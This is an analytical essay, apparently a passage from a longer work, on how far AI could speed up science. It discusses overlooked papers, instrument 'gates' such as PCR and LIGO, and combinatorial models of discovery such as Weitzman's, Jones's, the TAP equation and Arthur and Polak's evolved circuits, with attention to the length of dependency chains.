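AI should be best at dealing with neglect, because a system that reads the whole literature doesn't miss a paper for being old, obscure or in another field. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* raises the possibility that a more systematic understanding of such papers could speed up science. (Whether AI can also combine neglected papers into new hypotheses is a separate question.)

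In medicine, faster reading alone would save a modest amount of time. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* (2025) reports that 22 new treatments in German cancer guidelines took an average of about nine years to go from first human trial to recommendation. When the recommendation rested on a large final-stage trial, it came an average of 1.7 years after the trial's publication. If software cut those 1.7 years to zero, the process would take about 7.3 years instead of nine, a speed-up of 1.2 times. This estimate is rough because the two averages don't cover exactly the same treatments.

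An AI system that searches the whole literature must also select which papers deserve attention. Van Raan told the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that most papers nobody notices will stay unnoticed because they aren't interesting. If one in 1,000 of a million little-cited papers is valuable, and a system flags 90% of the valuable ones and 1% of the rest, it would flag 900 valuable papers and 9,990 others. Experts would then have to read about 12 papers to find each valuable one, instead of 1,000, but they would still have nearly 11,000 to check.

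Suppose that AI systems also write papers, and that the share of valuable ones falls to one in 10,000. Experts using the same filter would then have to read about 112 papers to find each valuable one. Critics of AI in science worry about this because scientists' attention is limited and universities reward people for publishing a lot. Johan Chu and James Evans found in 2021 that when a field publishes more papers, citations concentrate on work that is already famous and new papers have more trouble getting noticed. Their evidence predates current AI systems, but it suggests that a large increase in results could make neglect worse.

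The early evidence on AI is mixed. In December 2025 Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* that researchers who adopt language models post more preprints (papers that haven't been through peer review) and cite a more varied set of earlier work. We would expect both results if AI helps people find neglected papers but also adds to the number they have to search. The team also found that sophisticated writing had become a less reliable sign of quality, which makes it harder for readers to decide quickly what to skip.

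AI could also increase the attention available for new results, if it can check results as well as produce them. This already largely works in mathematics, where proof assistants can check AI-written proofs and people need to check only that the definitions and theorem statements match what was intended. In biology, checking a surprising claim usually means repeating an experiment, which takes laboratory time whether a person or an AI reads the paper.

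An AI system trained on the literature of 1944 would have absorbed the tetranucleotide hypothesis, so it might not have seen what Avery's result meant. A good system might have noticed how crude the measurements supporting the hypothesis were and proposed better ones, perhaps saving a year or two, but it would still have needed Chargaff's chromatography to make them.

Resistance is harder to judge. Polanyi believed that defending his theory any longer would have ended his career if he hadn't also published more acceptable work. An AI system has no career to lose, but it may learn from its training data that a theory is disreputable. The people who fund experiments and approve drugs would also still need persuading.

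Polanyi himself didn't think scientists had treated him unreasonably. He held that science needs a dominant view of how things work and a strong presumption against evidence that contradicts it. By Hook's account, Stent likewise thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims, because they would otherwise be overwhelmed by false leads. That argument gets weaker where AI makes claims easy to check, as in mathematics, and stronger where AI produces claims faster than laboratories can test them.

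## Finding the steps that waited for a new instrument

Chargaff could measure the four units of DNA only after other chemists had developed paper chromatography. A technique like this is a gate, meaning a single step, often a new instrument, on which many later results depend. It makes a class of measurements possible, and the results that needed those measurements then appear together. If 50 results need the same telescope and lack nothing else, a one-year delay in the telescope delays all 50 by a year.

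### A cheap gate and an expensive one

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA. Heat separates the two strands, short pieces of synthetic DNA called primers attach at the ends of the stretch, and an enzyme builds a new strand from each primer. Each cycle of these steps roughly doubles the number of copies, so 30 cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion.

Kary Mullis had the idea for PCR in 1983 at the biotech company Cetus, where his job was making short pieces of DNA. He had a first result by the end of that year, and a Cetus team published the method in 1985. PCR needed an enzyme that copies DNA, which Arthur Kornberg's laboratory had found in 1956. It also needed the sequence at both ends of the target, which was much easier to get after Frederick Sanger's 1977 sequencing method. The last prerequisite was a quick way to make primers, which chemists had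 by about 1981, only about two years before Mullis's idea.

Kjell Kleppe, Har Gobind Khorana and colleagues described nearly the same procedure as the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) in 1971, 12 years before Kary Mullis thought of PCR. Primers were then very laborious to make and biologists knew few DNA sequences, so most of the delay seems to have been necessary.

*Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) says the materials for PCR cost less than a few hundred dollars and lists Mullis as the only person who made the tool. That account leaves out the salaries at Cetus, where seven people signed the 1985 paper, and all the earlier work on enzymes and primers.

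Detecting gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein predicted in 1916, required a much more expensive instrument. The American observatory LIGO splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two four-kilometre arms and compares them when they return. A passing wave changes the relative length of the arms by less than a hundredth of the width of a proton. LIGO needed lasers (invented in 1960), extremely good mirrors, a very high vacuum, isolation from ground vibrations, and a way to hold the laser's frequency steady, which Ronald Drever and colleagues published in 1983.

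Rainer Weiss worked out the basic design of LIGO and its main sources of noise in 1972. LIGO first detected gravitational waves 43 years later, after the US National Science Foundation had spent about $1.1 billion on it.

| Period | Main activity | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1989 | Design studies and prototypes | 17 |
| 1989–1994 | Approval, funding and choice of sites | 5 |
| 1994–2002 | Construction and tuning | 8 |
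| 2002–2010 | Observing with the first detectors, which found nothing | 8 |
| 2010–2015 | Rebuilding with better components | 5 |

These periods overlapped somewhat, since physicists were designing the better components while the first detectors were running. Some of the five years spent getting approval and funding was just waiting.

### Was it really a gate?

If discoveries had to wait for an instrument, they should cluster after its introduction, and some should be results that no other method could have reached. The instrument should also have had no good substitute at the time.

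LIGO easily passes the clustering test. Nobody had directly detected a gravitational wave before September 2015, and by 2021 LIGO and its European partner Virgo had catalogued 90 events. PCR also does well, since Krauss counts 10 major discoveries that used it. But clustering is weak evidence on its own. Scientists switch to a popular tool even for work they could have done another way, and a burst of funding can pay for both an instrument and the people who make discoveries with it.

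Before PCR, biologists copied DNA by putting it into bacteria and letting them multiply. In 1984 a team used this method to read short pieces of DNA from the quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra. Biologists later used PCR and found that the bacteria had introduced errors. So biologists could study ancient DNA without PCR, but only slowly and unreliably.

LIGO had a partial substitute too. *Big and Small* (2010), which lists ten Nobel-winning discoveries in astronomy, dates the discovery of gravitational radiation to 1974–78. Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor had used a radio telescope to find two stars orbiting each other, and the orbit turned out to be shrinking just as it should if the stars were giving off gravitational waves. Astronomers therefore didn't need LIGO to claim that the waves exist, but they did need it to observe black holes merging, because no radio telescope could have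 done that.

An instrument can be necessary for one result and merely helpful for another, so a graph should connect it only to the results that required it.

### What a gate looks like in a graph

On a graph, a gate should look like a narrow waist, with many prerequisites leading into it and many results leading out. Sabrin and Dovrolis (2017), in *The Hourglass Effect in Hierarchical Dependency Networks*, measure this with path centrality, the number of complete paths that run through a node:

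P(v) = (paths from the starting points to v) × (paths from v to the end points)

Path centrality is like the link weights in main path analysis, except that it applies to nodes. If three prerequisites lead to an instrument and the instrument leads to five results, the instrument's path centrality is 3 × 5 = 15.

Sabrin and Dovrolis then look for the core, the smallest set of nodes that covers nearly all the paths. They compare its size with the core of a flattened network, which connects the starting points directly to the end points:

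H = 1 − (size of core)/(size of flattened core)

In the example, one node covers all 15 paths, but the flattened network needs three, so H = 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. With 20 prerequisites and 50 results, H would be 0.95.

They applied this to two pieces of software, the metabolism of two animals and two sets of US Supreme Court cases. All six networks had small cores, with H between 0.75 and 0.89. In the network about abortion, four of 1,502 court cases covered 95% of the paths. But between about 20% and 80% of nodes, depending on the network, had no path to or from the core.

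None of these is a network of scientific results, and a narrow waist wouldn't prove that science had gates. Sabrin and Dovrolis explain the hourglass shape with a model in which new modules tend to reuse existing ones. Scientists do the same when they choose PCR because a machine is already down the hall. Those choices give PCR a high path centrality even where bacteria would have been good enough.

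Path centrality also can't distinguish instruments that are both necessary from instruments that could replace each other. Suppose five results all have links from a telescope and a spectrograph, and both instruments have the same three prerequisites. Each instrument lies on 15 of the 30 paths, whether the results require both instruments or could use either one. The instruments are gates only if the results require both, so somebody has to label each link as necessary or replaceable before the measure can identify a gate.

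### How well citations record instruments

Instruments are probably underrepresented in citation networks. A biologist who uses a centrifuge may name its manufacturer in the methods section without citing whoever invented it, and authors often stop citing a technique once everyone knows it. An instrument's prerequisites are even harder to trace. Much of what engineers know about welding a four-kilometre vacuum pipe is in drawings and contracts that no physics paper cites.

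There is some evidence against this. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, used a machine-learning classifier to sort more than 3 million papers. The share that mainly contributed a new method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. Some of the most cited papers ever are methods papers, such as Oliver Lowry's 1951 paper on measuring protein.

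But their methods include algorithms and software as well as instruments, and they attribute much of the rise to computing. Lowry's method is a recipe that its users can cite, whereas people who buy a microscope often cite nothing. Methods papers also made up 30% to 50% of papers at every level of citation, from the top 1% to the bottom 1%. So many are hardly cited that most of them can't be important gates.

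The timing of the rise is also a bit suspicious. Among the top 1% of papers, the share of methods papers grew by 0.11 percentage points a year before 1988 and by 3.42 points a year from 1988 to 1991. Web of Science, one of the two databases, began including abstracts around 1991. If the classifier relied on abstracts, that change could explain part of the jump.

### Tools or theories?

Derek de Solla Price argued in a 1984 paper that new laboratory techniques often lead to new science and technology, and that historians give theory too much credit. Galileo's telescope fits his account well. Galileo improved a device that Dutch spectacle-makers had invented for other purposes, then used it to discover moons around Jupiter that no theory had predicted.

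The physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar case in *Imagined Worlds* (1997). He counted about 20 scientific revolutions driven by tools over 500 years and seven driven by concepts. The count depends on his judgment of what a revolution is, so it illustrates his view more than it supports it.

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that a discovery requires scientists to recognise both that something exists and what it is. An instrument can help them detect something without establishing what it is. In 1890 Arthur Goodspeed and William Jennings accidentally made an X-ray photograph in Philadelphia, but they didn't realise what it was until Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays five years later.

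Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, finds that discoveries awarded the physics Nobel over the past 53 years fit Kuhn's account. Scientists observed some of them before understanding them, and predicted others before anyone observed them. Einstein predicted gravitational waves 99 years before LIGO first detected them. Probably nobody would have paid for LIGO without a theory that predicted what it should find.

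The historian Peter Galison also showed how theory can influence what counts as a finding. In *How Experiments End* (1987), he describes how Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of iron in 1915 and got the value their theory predicted. Later experiments showed that this value was wrong by a factor of two. But in *Image and Logic* (1997), Galison argues that theorists, experimenters and instrument makers have separate traditions, which change at different times, so theory doesn't always lead.

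Krauss is closer to Price and Dyson, and concludes that the most important tools generally come from practical faults in earlier tools rather than from abstract theory. Several of his own examples relied on theory more than this suggests. Max von Laue, a theorist, reasoned that crystals should scatter X-rays in a regular pattern, and two other physicists did the experiment. Charles Townes's maser, the forerunner of the laser, used a process that Einstein had predicted in 1917.

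The length of a chain depends less on whether theory or instruments usually come first than on whether they have to wait for each other. With LIGO, they mostly didn't. Relativists first simulated a complete merger of two black holes in 2005, when the first detectors were already running. Physicists needed such simulations to work out the masses of the black holes, but the software that first detected the signal in 2015 searched for any sudden burst and didn't need them.

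### Krauss's 761 discoveries

The largest data set on this question comes from *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024). It covers 761 major discoveries, including all 533 that won Nobel Prizes in science from 1901 to 2022. The other 228 come from seven books about great scientists and their discoveries. Krauss concludes that all 761 required a sophisticated method or instrument.

This is less impressive than it sounds because his definition includes mathematics and statistics. For example, Roger Penrose's proof about black holes counts as a discovery made with a sophisticated method. Statistical methods were used in 62% of the discoveries, but those discoveries didn't necessarily have to wait for a new statistical method. The sample also leaves out instruments that led to nothing important, so it can't show how often new ones lead to important discoveries.

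A more useful figure for identifying gates is that 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries, or 28%, were methods or tools. For the rest, AcademicJobs, a careers website, reports from another of Krauss's studies that the discoverers had built the tool they used in 25% of all the Nobel discoveries and had taken it from somebody else in 47%.

According to the same summary, the gap between a tool and the discovery it made possible averaged 30 years in the 1800s, whereas 51% of discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool. These second-hand figures don't show how much the typical gap shrank, because the first is an average, which a few very long gaps can raise a lot, and the second is a share. If the typical gap did shrink to about four years, AI has less time to save by finding overlooked uses for existing tools, and building the tools takes up a larger part of the chain.

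Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026) uses the same kind of data to argue that apparently lucky discoveries follow shortly after a new tool, which other researchers could have used to find the same thing. One of his examples is the discharge tube, which Röntgen used to discover X-rays. Physicists had been using such tubes since the 1870s, about 20 years before his discovery. The gap is only a few years if the tool is Philipp Lenard's improved tube of the early 1890s, so the answer depends on the size of the step, as it did with the movie camera.

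Krauss also finds that the ten tools behind the most Nobel discoveries were cheap to develop. Ernst Ruska's first electron microscope cost about $2,800 in 2025 prices, and Ernest Lawrence's first working accelerator cost $467. But these were prototypes, and the accelerators that later found new particles cost far more. Ranking tools by how many discoveries used them also favours tools that many laboratories can afford.

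*Big and Small* suggests the opposite trend for astronomy, where large facilities became more important over time. Its evidence is ten discoveries and a subjective scale of size, and one of the ten is Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar's theoretical work on stars. Both findings could still be right, since cheap tools may be common in chemistry and biology while astronomers increasingly need billion-dollar facilities.

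### How much of the building time could AI save?

AI can already help with several parts of gravitational-wave detection. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari reported in April 2025 that an AI search had produced more than 50 detector designs that should outperform a planned next-generation design. The results come from simulations, and nobody has built the detectors. In September 2025 a team from Google DeepMind, LIGO and the Gran Sasso Science Institute reported that, in a test on a real detector, their AI controller cut the noise from one of LIGO's mirror-control systems by a factor of more than 30 in an important range of frequencies. Maximilian Dax and colleagues trained a neural network that can work out the properties of a neutron-star merger in about a second, which helps astronomers point telescopes at it quickly.

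If this kind of help from AI had made LIGO's 17 years of design ten times faster, the first detection would have taken 27.7 years instead of 43, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. The tenfold assumption is generous, because physicists spent some of the design years building prototypes.

A better design might also have let physicists build the improved detectors at once and skip the last 13 years in the table. That would leave 14.7 years, a speed-up of 2.9 times. But the funders would have had to trust a much more ambitious machine before the simpler one had worked.

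The Indian government approved a copy of LIGO in principle in 2016 and approved the full funding in 2023, with completion expected in about 2030. Half of those roughly 14 years passed before construction was fully funded. A faster designer would have saved almost none of this time, because the builders started with a proven design and many components that the Americans had already made.

By contrast, a biologist could test PCR on a bench within months. Once the prerequisites for a tool like this exist, AI could shorten most of the remaining work. Software tools may be faster still, and Krauss and colleagues suggest AI agents could increasingly build them.

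So it would help to know which kind of tool scientists are waiting for now. The best-known attempt at a list is the *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*, published in April 2025 by Convergent Research, a nonprofit that helps set up tool-building projects. The map lists gaps in 20 fields and the "foundational capabilities" that could fill them, based on hundreds of conversations with scientists and others.

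Some entries are instruments, such as drone-mounted radar for measuring ice sheets and ways to record changes inside living cells. Many others are datasets, computer models or institutions, including new kinds of science funder. The entry *Limited Understanding of the Chemical Reaction Space* describes a need for better maps of chemical reactions and an open dataset that combines different measurements of the same chemicals. AI can help organise and analyse such data, but somebody still has to make the missing measurements.

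The map lists suspected gates, and its makers warn that it is neither comprehensive nor a ranking. It links gaps to capabilities but doesn't systematically record which capabilities need others first, so it can't be used to measure depth. *Launching Convergent's Substack* (2025) argues that missing technologies, rather than a lack of talent, hold science back. Convergent Research has an interest in that answer because it raises money to build such technologies. Amodei could reply that building them requires talented people or AI systems.

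Convergent Research's projects are much smaller than LIGO. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025) describes projects with teams of 10 to 30 people, budgets of $20 million to $50 million, and deadlines of three to seven years. A hundred such projects would cost $2 billion to $5 billion, roughly two to five times as much as LIGO, and could run at the same time if none needed another's results.

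## Projecting chains into unexplored science: recombinant growth and the adjacent possible

All the graphs so far record past discoveries. Nobody can draw the graph of the next century of science, so estimating its depth requires a model of how new results arise from old ones. Most of these models treat a discovery as a combination of existing things, much as Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press.

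The central concept, the adjacent possible, comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. It is the set of things that people, or nature, can reach in one step from what already exists. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes his definition for chemistry, the molecules "one reaction step away from the actual". The set changes whenever something new appears, because the new thing can combine with everything else. A result that needs a chain of ten earlier ones enters the adjacent possible only once the tenth exists. A rule for how things combine can show how long such chains are, which the concept alone does not.

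### Pairs of ideas and the limit on testing

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman used perhaps the simplest rule, that new ideas are pairs of old ones. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. The blog post *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example with 100 initial ideas, where 1% of pairs turn out to be useful. Researchers test all 4,950 pairs and gain 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and these yield another 61 ideas.

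The table continues the example and adds a second case, in which researchers can test only 10,000 pairs per round.

| Round | New pairs if researchers test everything | Ideas if they test everything | Ideas with at most 10,000 tests | Untested pairs left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,950 | 149 | 149 | 0 |
| 2 | 6,076 | 210 | 210 | 0 |
| 3 | 10,919 | 319 | 310 | 919 |
| 4 | 28,776 | 607 | 410 | 16,869 |
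| 5 | 133,200 | 1,939 | 510 | 42,819 |
| 6 | 1,694,970 | 18,889 | 610 | 78,769 |

When researchers test every pair, each new pair must include at least one idea from the previous round, because they have already tried all the older pairs. Each idea from round 6 therefore ends a chain of exactly seven ideas, including the starting idea. The graph has almost 19,000 ideas and a depth of only 7, so it widens much faster than it deepens. Amodei's two views about speed-up require a graph of this shape.

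With the limit on testing, researchers gain only 100 ideas a round, however many pairs are waiting. Weitzman thought real growth is likewise limited by how many ideas people can process rather than by how many they can think up. In the terms used earlier, labour is the constraint. As with Price's apples, extra testing would first clear the backlog. After that, researchers could advance at most one layer per round.

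The useful share probably doesn't stay at 1%. It could fall as researchers use up the obvious pairs or rise as they learn which kinds of pairs tend to work.

### Predicting which combinations will work

In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, AI raises the useful share by predicting which combinations deserve a test. Their rule allows combinations of any size. A researcher who knows n ideas can include or leave out each one, which gives 2^n combinations, or about a million for 20 ideas. The number of discoveries is then proportional to

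(2^(θn) − 1)/θ

where θ measures how well researchers search this space. As θ approaches zero, the formula becomes n × ln 2, so discoveries grow only in proportion to what the researcher knows. Agrawal and his colleagues compare this to starting from a combination that works and changing one component at a time. A slightly higher θ makes a large difference. For a researcher who knows 20 ideas, raising θ from zero to 0.1 increases output from about 14 units to 30. For one who knows 100 ideas, it increases output from 69 units to 10,230.

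AI could help mainly by improving literature search, which would let each researcher draw on more ideas, and by improving prediction, which would raise θ. But Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ always falls back toward zero as knowledge grows, because the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any method of prediction. In their model, an AI system that raises θ therefore speeds up growth for a while without changing its long-run rate. If θ stayed even slightly above zero, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. They say they find the assumption that θ falls to zero appealing partly because it avoids this result, so the model isn't independent evidence that the benefits of AI will fade.

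The model also contains no chains. Better prediction reduces the number of failed tests, but how much time this saves depends on how researchers run the tests. Suppose that one of 100 candidate combinations works. Researchers who test one at a time need about 50 tests on average, or five or six if an AI system narrows the list to ten. If they could test all 100 at once, narrowing the list would save money but no time. A later model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, assumes that researchers run costly tests one at a time, in the order that AI ranks them.

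The same team now divides research into four stages: choosing a question, finding an idea, designing something specific and testing it. Oettl (2026) argues in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that AI currently helps most with design and that the bottleneck then moves to testing, which for a drug takes more than ten years and costs about $2 billion. He expects software to move faster because its tests are digital too.

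This is plausible, but his formula doesn't produce it. He multiplies the productivity of the four stages, so making design ten times more productive makes the whole process ten times more productive, however slow the trials are. A bottleneck appears only if he adds the durations instead, as in Amdahl's law. If design took three years and trials took ten, designing ten times faster would cut the total from 13 years to 10.3.

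### Why so many combinations give only steady growth

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) offers an explanation for why incomes in rich countries have grown at a fairly steady rate even though combinations multiply this fast. It compares ideas to recipes. N ingredients allow 2^N recipes, each with a random quality, and people use only the best one they have found. After they have tried K recipes, the next one has about a 1 in K chance of beating the best so far, so improvements become rarer at the same pace as recipes multiply.

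Suppose that recipes become rarer by the same factor with every extra unit of quality, which statisticians call an exponential distribution. The best of K recipes then has a quality of about

ln K / a = N × ln 2 / a

where a describes how quickly good recipes thin out. With a = 1, ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes and a best quality of about 7. Twenty ingredients give a million recipes and a best quality of 14, and 40 give a trillion recipes and a best quality of 28. If researchers add 2% more ingredients a year, the best recipe also improves by 2% a year.

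The growth rate depends on how quality is distributed across recipes. If quality followed a bell curve, the best recipe would improve by 1% a year. If the logarithm of quality followed a bell curve, growth would keep accelerating, and with some other distributions it would slow down. Nobody knows which distribution describes undiscovered science.

Jones points out that nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors. He says the model includes this ordering implicitly, because new ideas can become ingredients. But no equation in the model requires one ingredient to be discovered before another. In its simplest version, ten times as many researchers add ingredients ten times as fast, so they would make a century of progress in a decade, and a hundred times as many would make it in a year. Jones also allows for diminishing returns to extra researchers,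 which slow this down but don't set a minimum time. Because the model leaves out critical paths, it can't show whether they would limit how much a century of progress could be compressed.

He also considers the objection that nobody could evaluate 2^N recipes. He replies that inventors may quickly reject bad combinations, as good chess players reject almost all possible lines of play. The economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Rejecting combinations this way works when people can recognise a bad idea by thinking about it, but a chemist often can't tell a useless molecule from a useful one without making it.

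Jones compares his model with data but doesn't fit it closely. An earlier model by Samuel Kortum implied that the number of valuable new ideas per year should stay constant, whereas Jones's implies that it should rise. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985, which was consistent with Kortum's model. By 2019 they received 186,000, and foreign inventors received even more. Changes in patent law could explain part of the increase. But the number of "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, also rose more than twentyfold over about a century, despite a wartime collapse and three flat decades after 1950. The evidence therefore favours Jones's model over Kortum's, but it can't be used to infer the length of chains.

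### Sudden take-off

Kauffman and his colleagues turned the adjacent possible into an equation, known as the TAP equation after the "theory of the adjacent possible". In Andrecut (2023), *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, its original purpose was to explain the explosion of new goods in the industrial revolution. *The TAP equation* (2022) gives it as

M(t+1) = M(t) × (1 − μ) + sum from i = 2 to M(t) of α(i) × C(M(t), i)

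Here M(t) is the number of things that exist at step t, μ is the share of them that disappears, C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i things from M(t), and α(i) is the fraction of those combinations that become new things. *Biocosmology* (2022) explains that α(i) should decrease as i grows, because larger combinations are presumably harder to find and test.

If nothing disappears and 1% of combinations of every size succeed, five things grow on average to 5.3 after one step, 6.6 after four and 14 after seven. The total then takes off, reaching about 220 at the eighth step and more than 10^64 at the ninth. Lower success rates for large combinations delay this jump. In a continuous-time version, *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) finds that the number becomes infinite in finite time.

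No real economy could complete the ninth step, which would require trying more combinations than there are atoms in the Earth. Weitzman's limit on testing would become the constraint on growth long before then. The take-off is also entirely in the graph's width. Each step adds at most one layer, so the 10^64 things are at most ten layers deep, counting the original five as the first layer.

The evidence for the equation is thin. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) claims that it "roughly" describes the complexity of tools over the past 2.8 million years and the evolution of molecules and species. Others have used similar models for world population and economic output. But many rules produce a long flat period followed by a steep rise. For example, *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* finds that Weitzman's pairing model also resembles 2,000 years of income per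 person. A curve of totals doesn't show whether the underlying graph is shallow or deep.

### Novelties that trigger other novelties

A gentler model uses an urn filled with coloured balls. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) adapts this classic probability exercise so that each novelty makes others possible. Each ball drawn at random goes back with ρ extra balls of the same colour, so familiar colours become more likely to come up again. If the colour has never come up before, ν + 1 balls of entirely new colours also go into the urn, which expands the adjacent possible.

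Let D be the number of different colours drawn after t draws. Each novelty uses up one undrawn colour and adds ν + 1, so the urn holds about νD balls of undrawn colours. If ν is smaller than ρ, repeats come to dominate and the total number of balls is about ρt. The chance that the next draw is a novelty is therefore about νD/(ρt), and solving for D gives

D grows as t^(ν/ρ)

With ν = 1 and ρ = 2, the number of novelties D grows with the square root of the number of draws t, so 100 times as many draws give ten times as many novelties. Without triggering, D would grow only with the logarithm of t, according to *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017).

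The urn model also determines how long chains get. Exactly one earlier novelty put each new colour into the urn, so the colours form a tree. The next new colour is equally likely to be any of those not yet drawn, and the typical chain in such a random tree has about ((ν + 1)/ν) × ln D links. With ν = 1, a hundredfold increase in novelties adds only about nine links. The Price model of citations has the same slow growth, and the urn result also depends on a strong assumption. A colour needs only one predecessor and can come up on the very next draw, whereas a discovery may need five earlier results and have to wait for the slowest.

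This is the best tested of the models. Tria and colleagues compared its predictions with records of Wikipedia edits, words in books, tags on websites and songs that people played online, and found similar patterns. But most of these novelties are new only to a particular person or text. Listeners could have played a song without first hearing the one that led them to it, so the fit doesn't show that scientific discoveries depend on one another in the same way.

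### Evolving an adding machine

In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004), Arthur and Polak tested serial dependence directly with a program that invented logic circuits. A logic circuit turns input bits, each 0 or 1, into output bits. The program usually started with a single component, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. It also had a list of "needs", useful functions such as comparing or adding two numbers.

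At each step, the program picked between 2 and 12 existing components at random, wired them together in various ways and tested the results. It kept any circuit that came closer to meeting a need than any earlier one, or that did the same job at lower cost. Each circuit it kept became a component for later steps.

Within 250,000 steps, or about 20 hours of computing, different runs produced a circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers, one that compares them, and others with eight inputs. When Arthur and Polak shortened the list to adders and a few functions that help build them, the program found a circuit for adding 8-bit numbers within 64,000 steps. There are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with the same numbers of inputs and outputs, so chance alone could not have produced this circuit in a single step.

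Arthur and Polak then removed one stepping stone, the full adder, from the list of needs. A full adder adds two bits plus a carry from the previous column, as people do when they add long numbers by hand. Without that need on the list, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps, although the list still included a 1-bit adder, which can't accept a carry, and the program could still keep circuits that were partly right. They also tried replacing the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size, and this worked less well too. A stepping stone seems to help only if it has some structure in common with the goal.

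In *The Nature of Technology*, Arthur concludes that the more complicated circuits "can only be constructed once the simpler ones are in place". He suggests that radar might not have developed without radio. But the experiment doesn't show that the full adder was a strict prerequisite for the 2-bit adder. When the full adder was on the list, the program occasionally found the 2-bit adder first, using circuits it had kept as partial progress toward the full adder. The search needed some of that partial progress, but not the finished circuit.

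An engineer who understands binary addition can design a 2-bit adder directly from 14 NAND gates. Much of the dependence on intermediate circuits therefore came from the search method. A program that wires parts together at random can find only circuits slightly more complex than the ones it already has, so it needs useful intermediate circuits to reach a complex one. A designer who understands the goal can take a larger step. If AI systems search more like the engineer than like the program, they may need fewer intermediate inventions than past inventors did. They will still need some, since the engineer's method relies on binary arithmetic, which somebody had to discover first.

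The experiment also produced gates. Arthur describes long periods in which almost nothing happened, followed by a key circuit and then a burst of others that used it. A full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, with 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders soon afterward. Real electronic components also improve in bursts. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied 1.74 million product records and looked closely at 29 measures of performance. They found that 78% of episodes of major improvement lasted a single year. But their data don't include prerequisites, and a manufacturer that releases a new product line every few years would produce the same pattern.

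The order of invention varied from run to run. In some runs, the program invented a circuit for "if A then B" before the simpler circuit for "not", and then built many later circuits from the "if A then B" circuit. This supports the earlier warning about historical order, because a historian of one of these runs could easily have concluded that "not" depended on "if A then B".

Goals had a large effect on speed. With the full list of needs, some runs took over 675,000 steps to find a 4-bit adder, more than ten times as long as the 8-bit adder took with the short list. But the short list left a narrower collection of circuits from which to build anything else. Something similar may be happening with AI in science. Oettl cites a 2026 study by Hao and colleagues of 41 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%.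 Concentrating on known goals could speed up the current chain of discoveries but leave fewer results for the next one to build on.

### Balanced trees and strict chains

One of the evolved circuits shows how much depth can vary for the same amount of work. An 8-way exclusive-or (XOR) circuit outputs 1 when an odd number of its eight inputs are 1, and seven 2-way XOR circuits are enough to build it. In a chain, the first circuit combines two inputs and each later one adds another input, which takes seven rounds. Alternatively, four circuits can each combine two inputs, two more can combine those results, and a last one can combine the remaining two, which takes three rounds.

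Joining n components two at a time takes n − 1 combinations. These take n − 1 rounds in a strict chain but only about log2(n) rounds in a balanced tree, because the number of separate pieces halves each round.

| Components | Rounds in a strict chain | Rounds in a balanced tree | Parallelism ratio of the balanced tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 102 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 20 | about 52,000 |

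The parallelism ratio of a strict chain is always 1, so extra workers wouldn't help at all.

If a millennium of progress requires ten times as many components as a century does, it would need only three or four more rounds than the century in a balanced tree, but would take ten times as long in a strict chain. Of these two structures, only the balanced tree would therefore fit Amodei's remark about 1,000 years of progress.

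Real examples can be close to either extreme. Making accurate screws from less accurate ones is a strict chain. LIGO was closer to a balanced tree, at least in part, because different teams could work on the lasers, mirrors and vacuum system before anyone combined them. Most of science is probably somewhere in between. The longest chain in the Lean proof of the Bender–Suzuki theorem is 459 declarations long. That is about 30 times as long as it would be in a balanced tree of the same size, but far shorter than it would be in a strict chain.

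A balanced tree divides the work well only if its parts can be tested separately. An engineer can check that a laser works before LIGO exists, but a biologist may not be able to tell whether half of a metabolic pathway is useful until the other half is in place.

### Durations, failures and evidence

All these models either assume that a step takes the same time at any depth or ignore time, so they may overstate the advantage of balanced trees. Suppose the first round of a 1,024-component tree takes one year and each later round takes twice as long as the one before, because larger systems take longer to assemble and test. The ten rounds then take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 years, the same as a strict chain of one-year steps.

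When researchers can try many combinations at once, failed combinations add more to the amount of work than to the minimum time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 laboratories making independent attempts have a better than 99% chance that at least one succeeds in the first round. Parallel attempts give no such advantage when researchers need each failure to choose the next attempt, which is common in research on poorly understood systems. The failures then form their own chain, and a record of successes, such as a patent database or Mathlib, would omit most of it.

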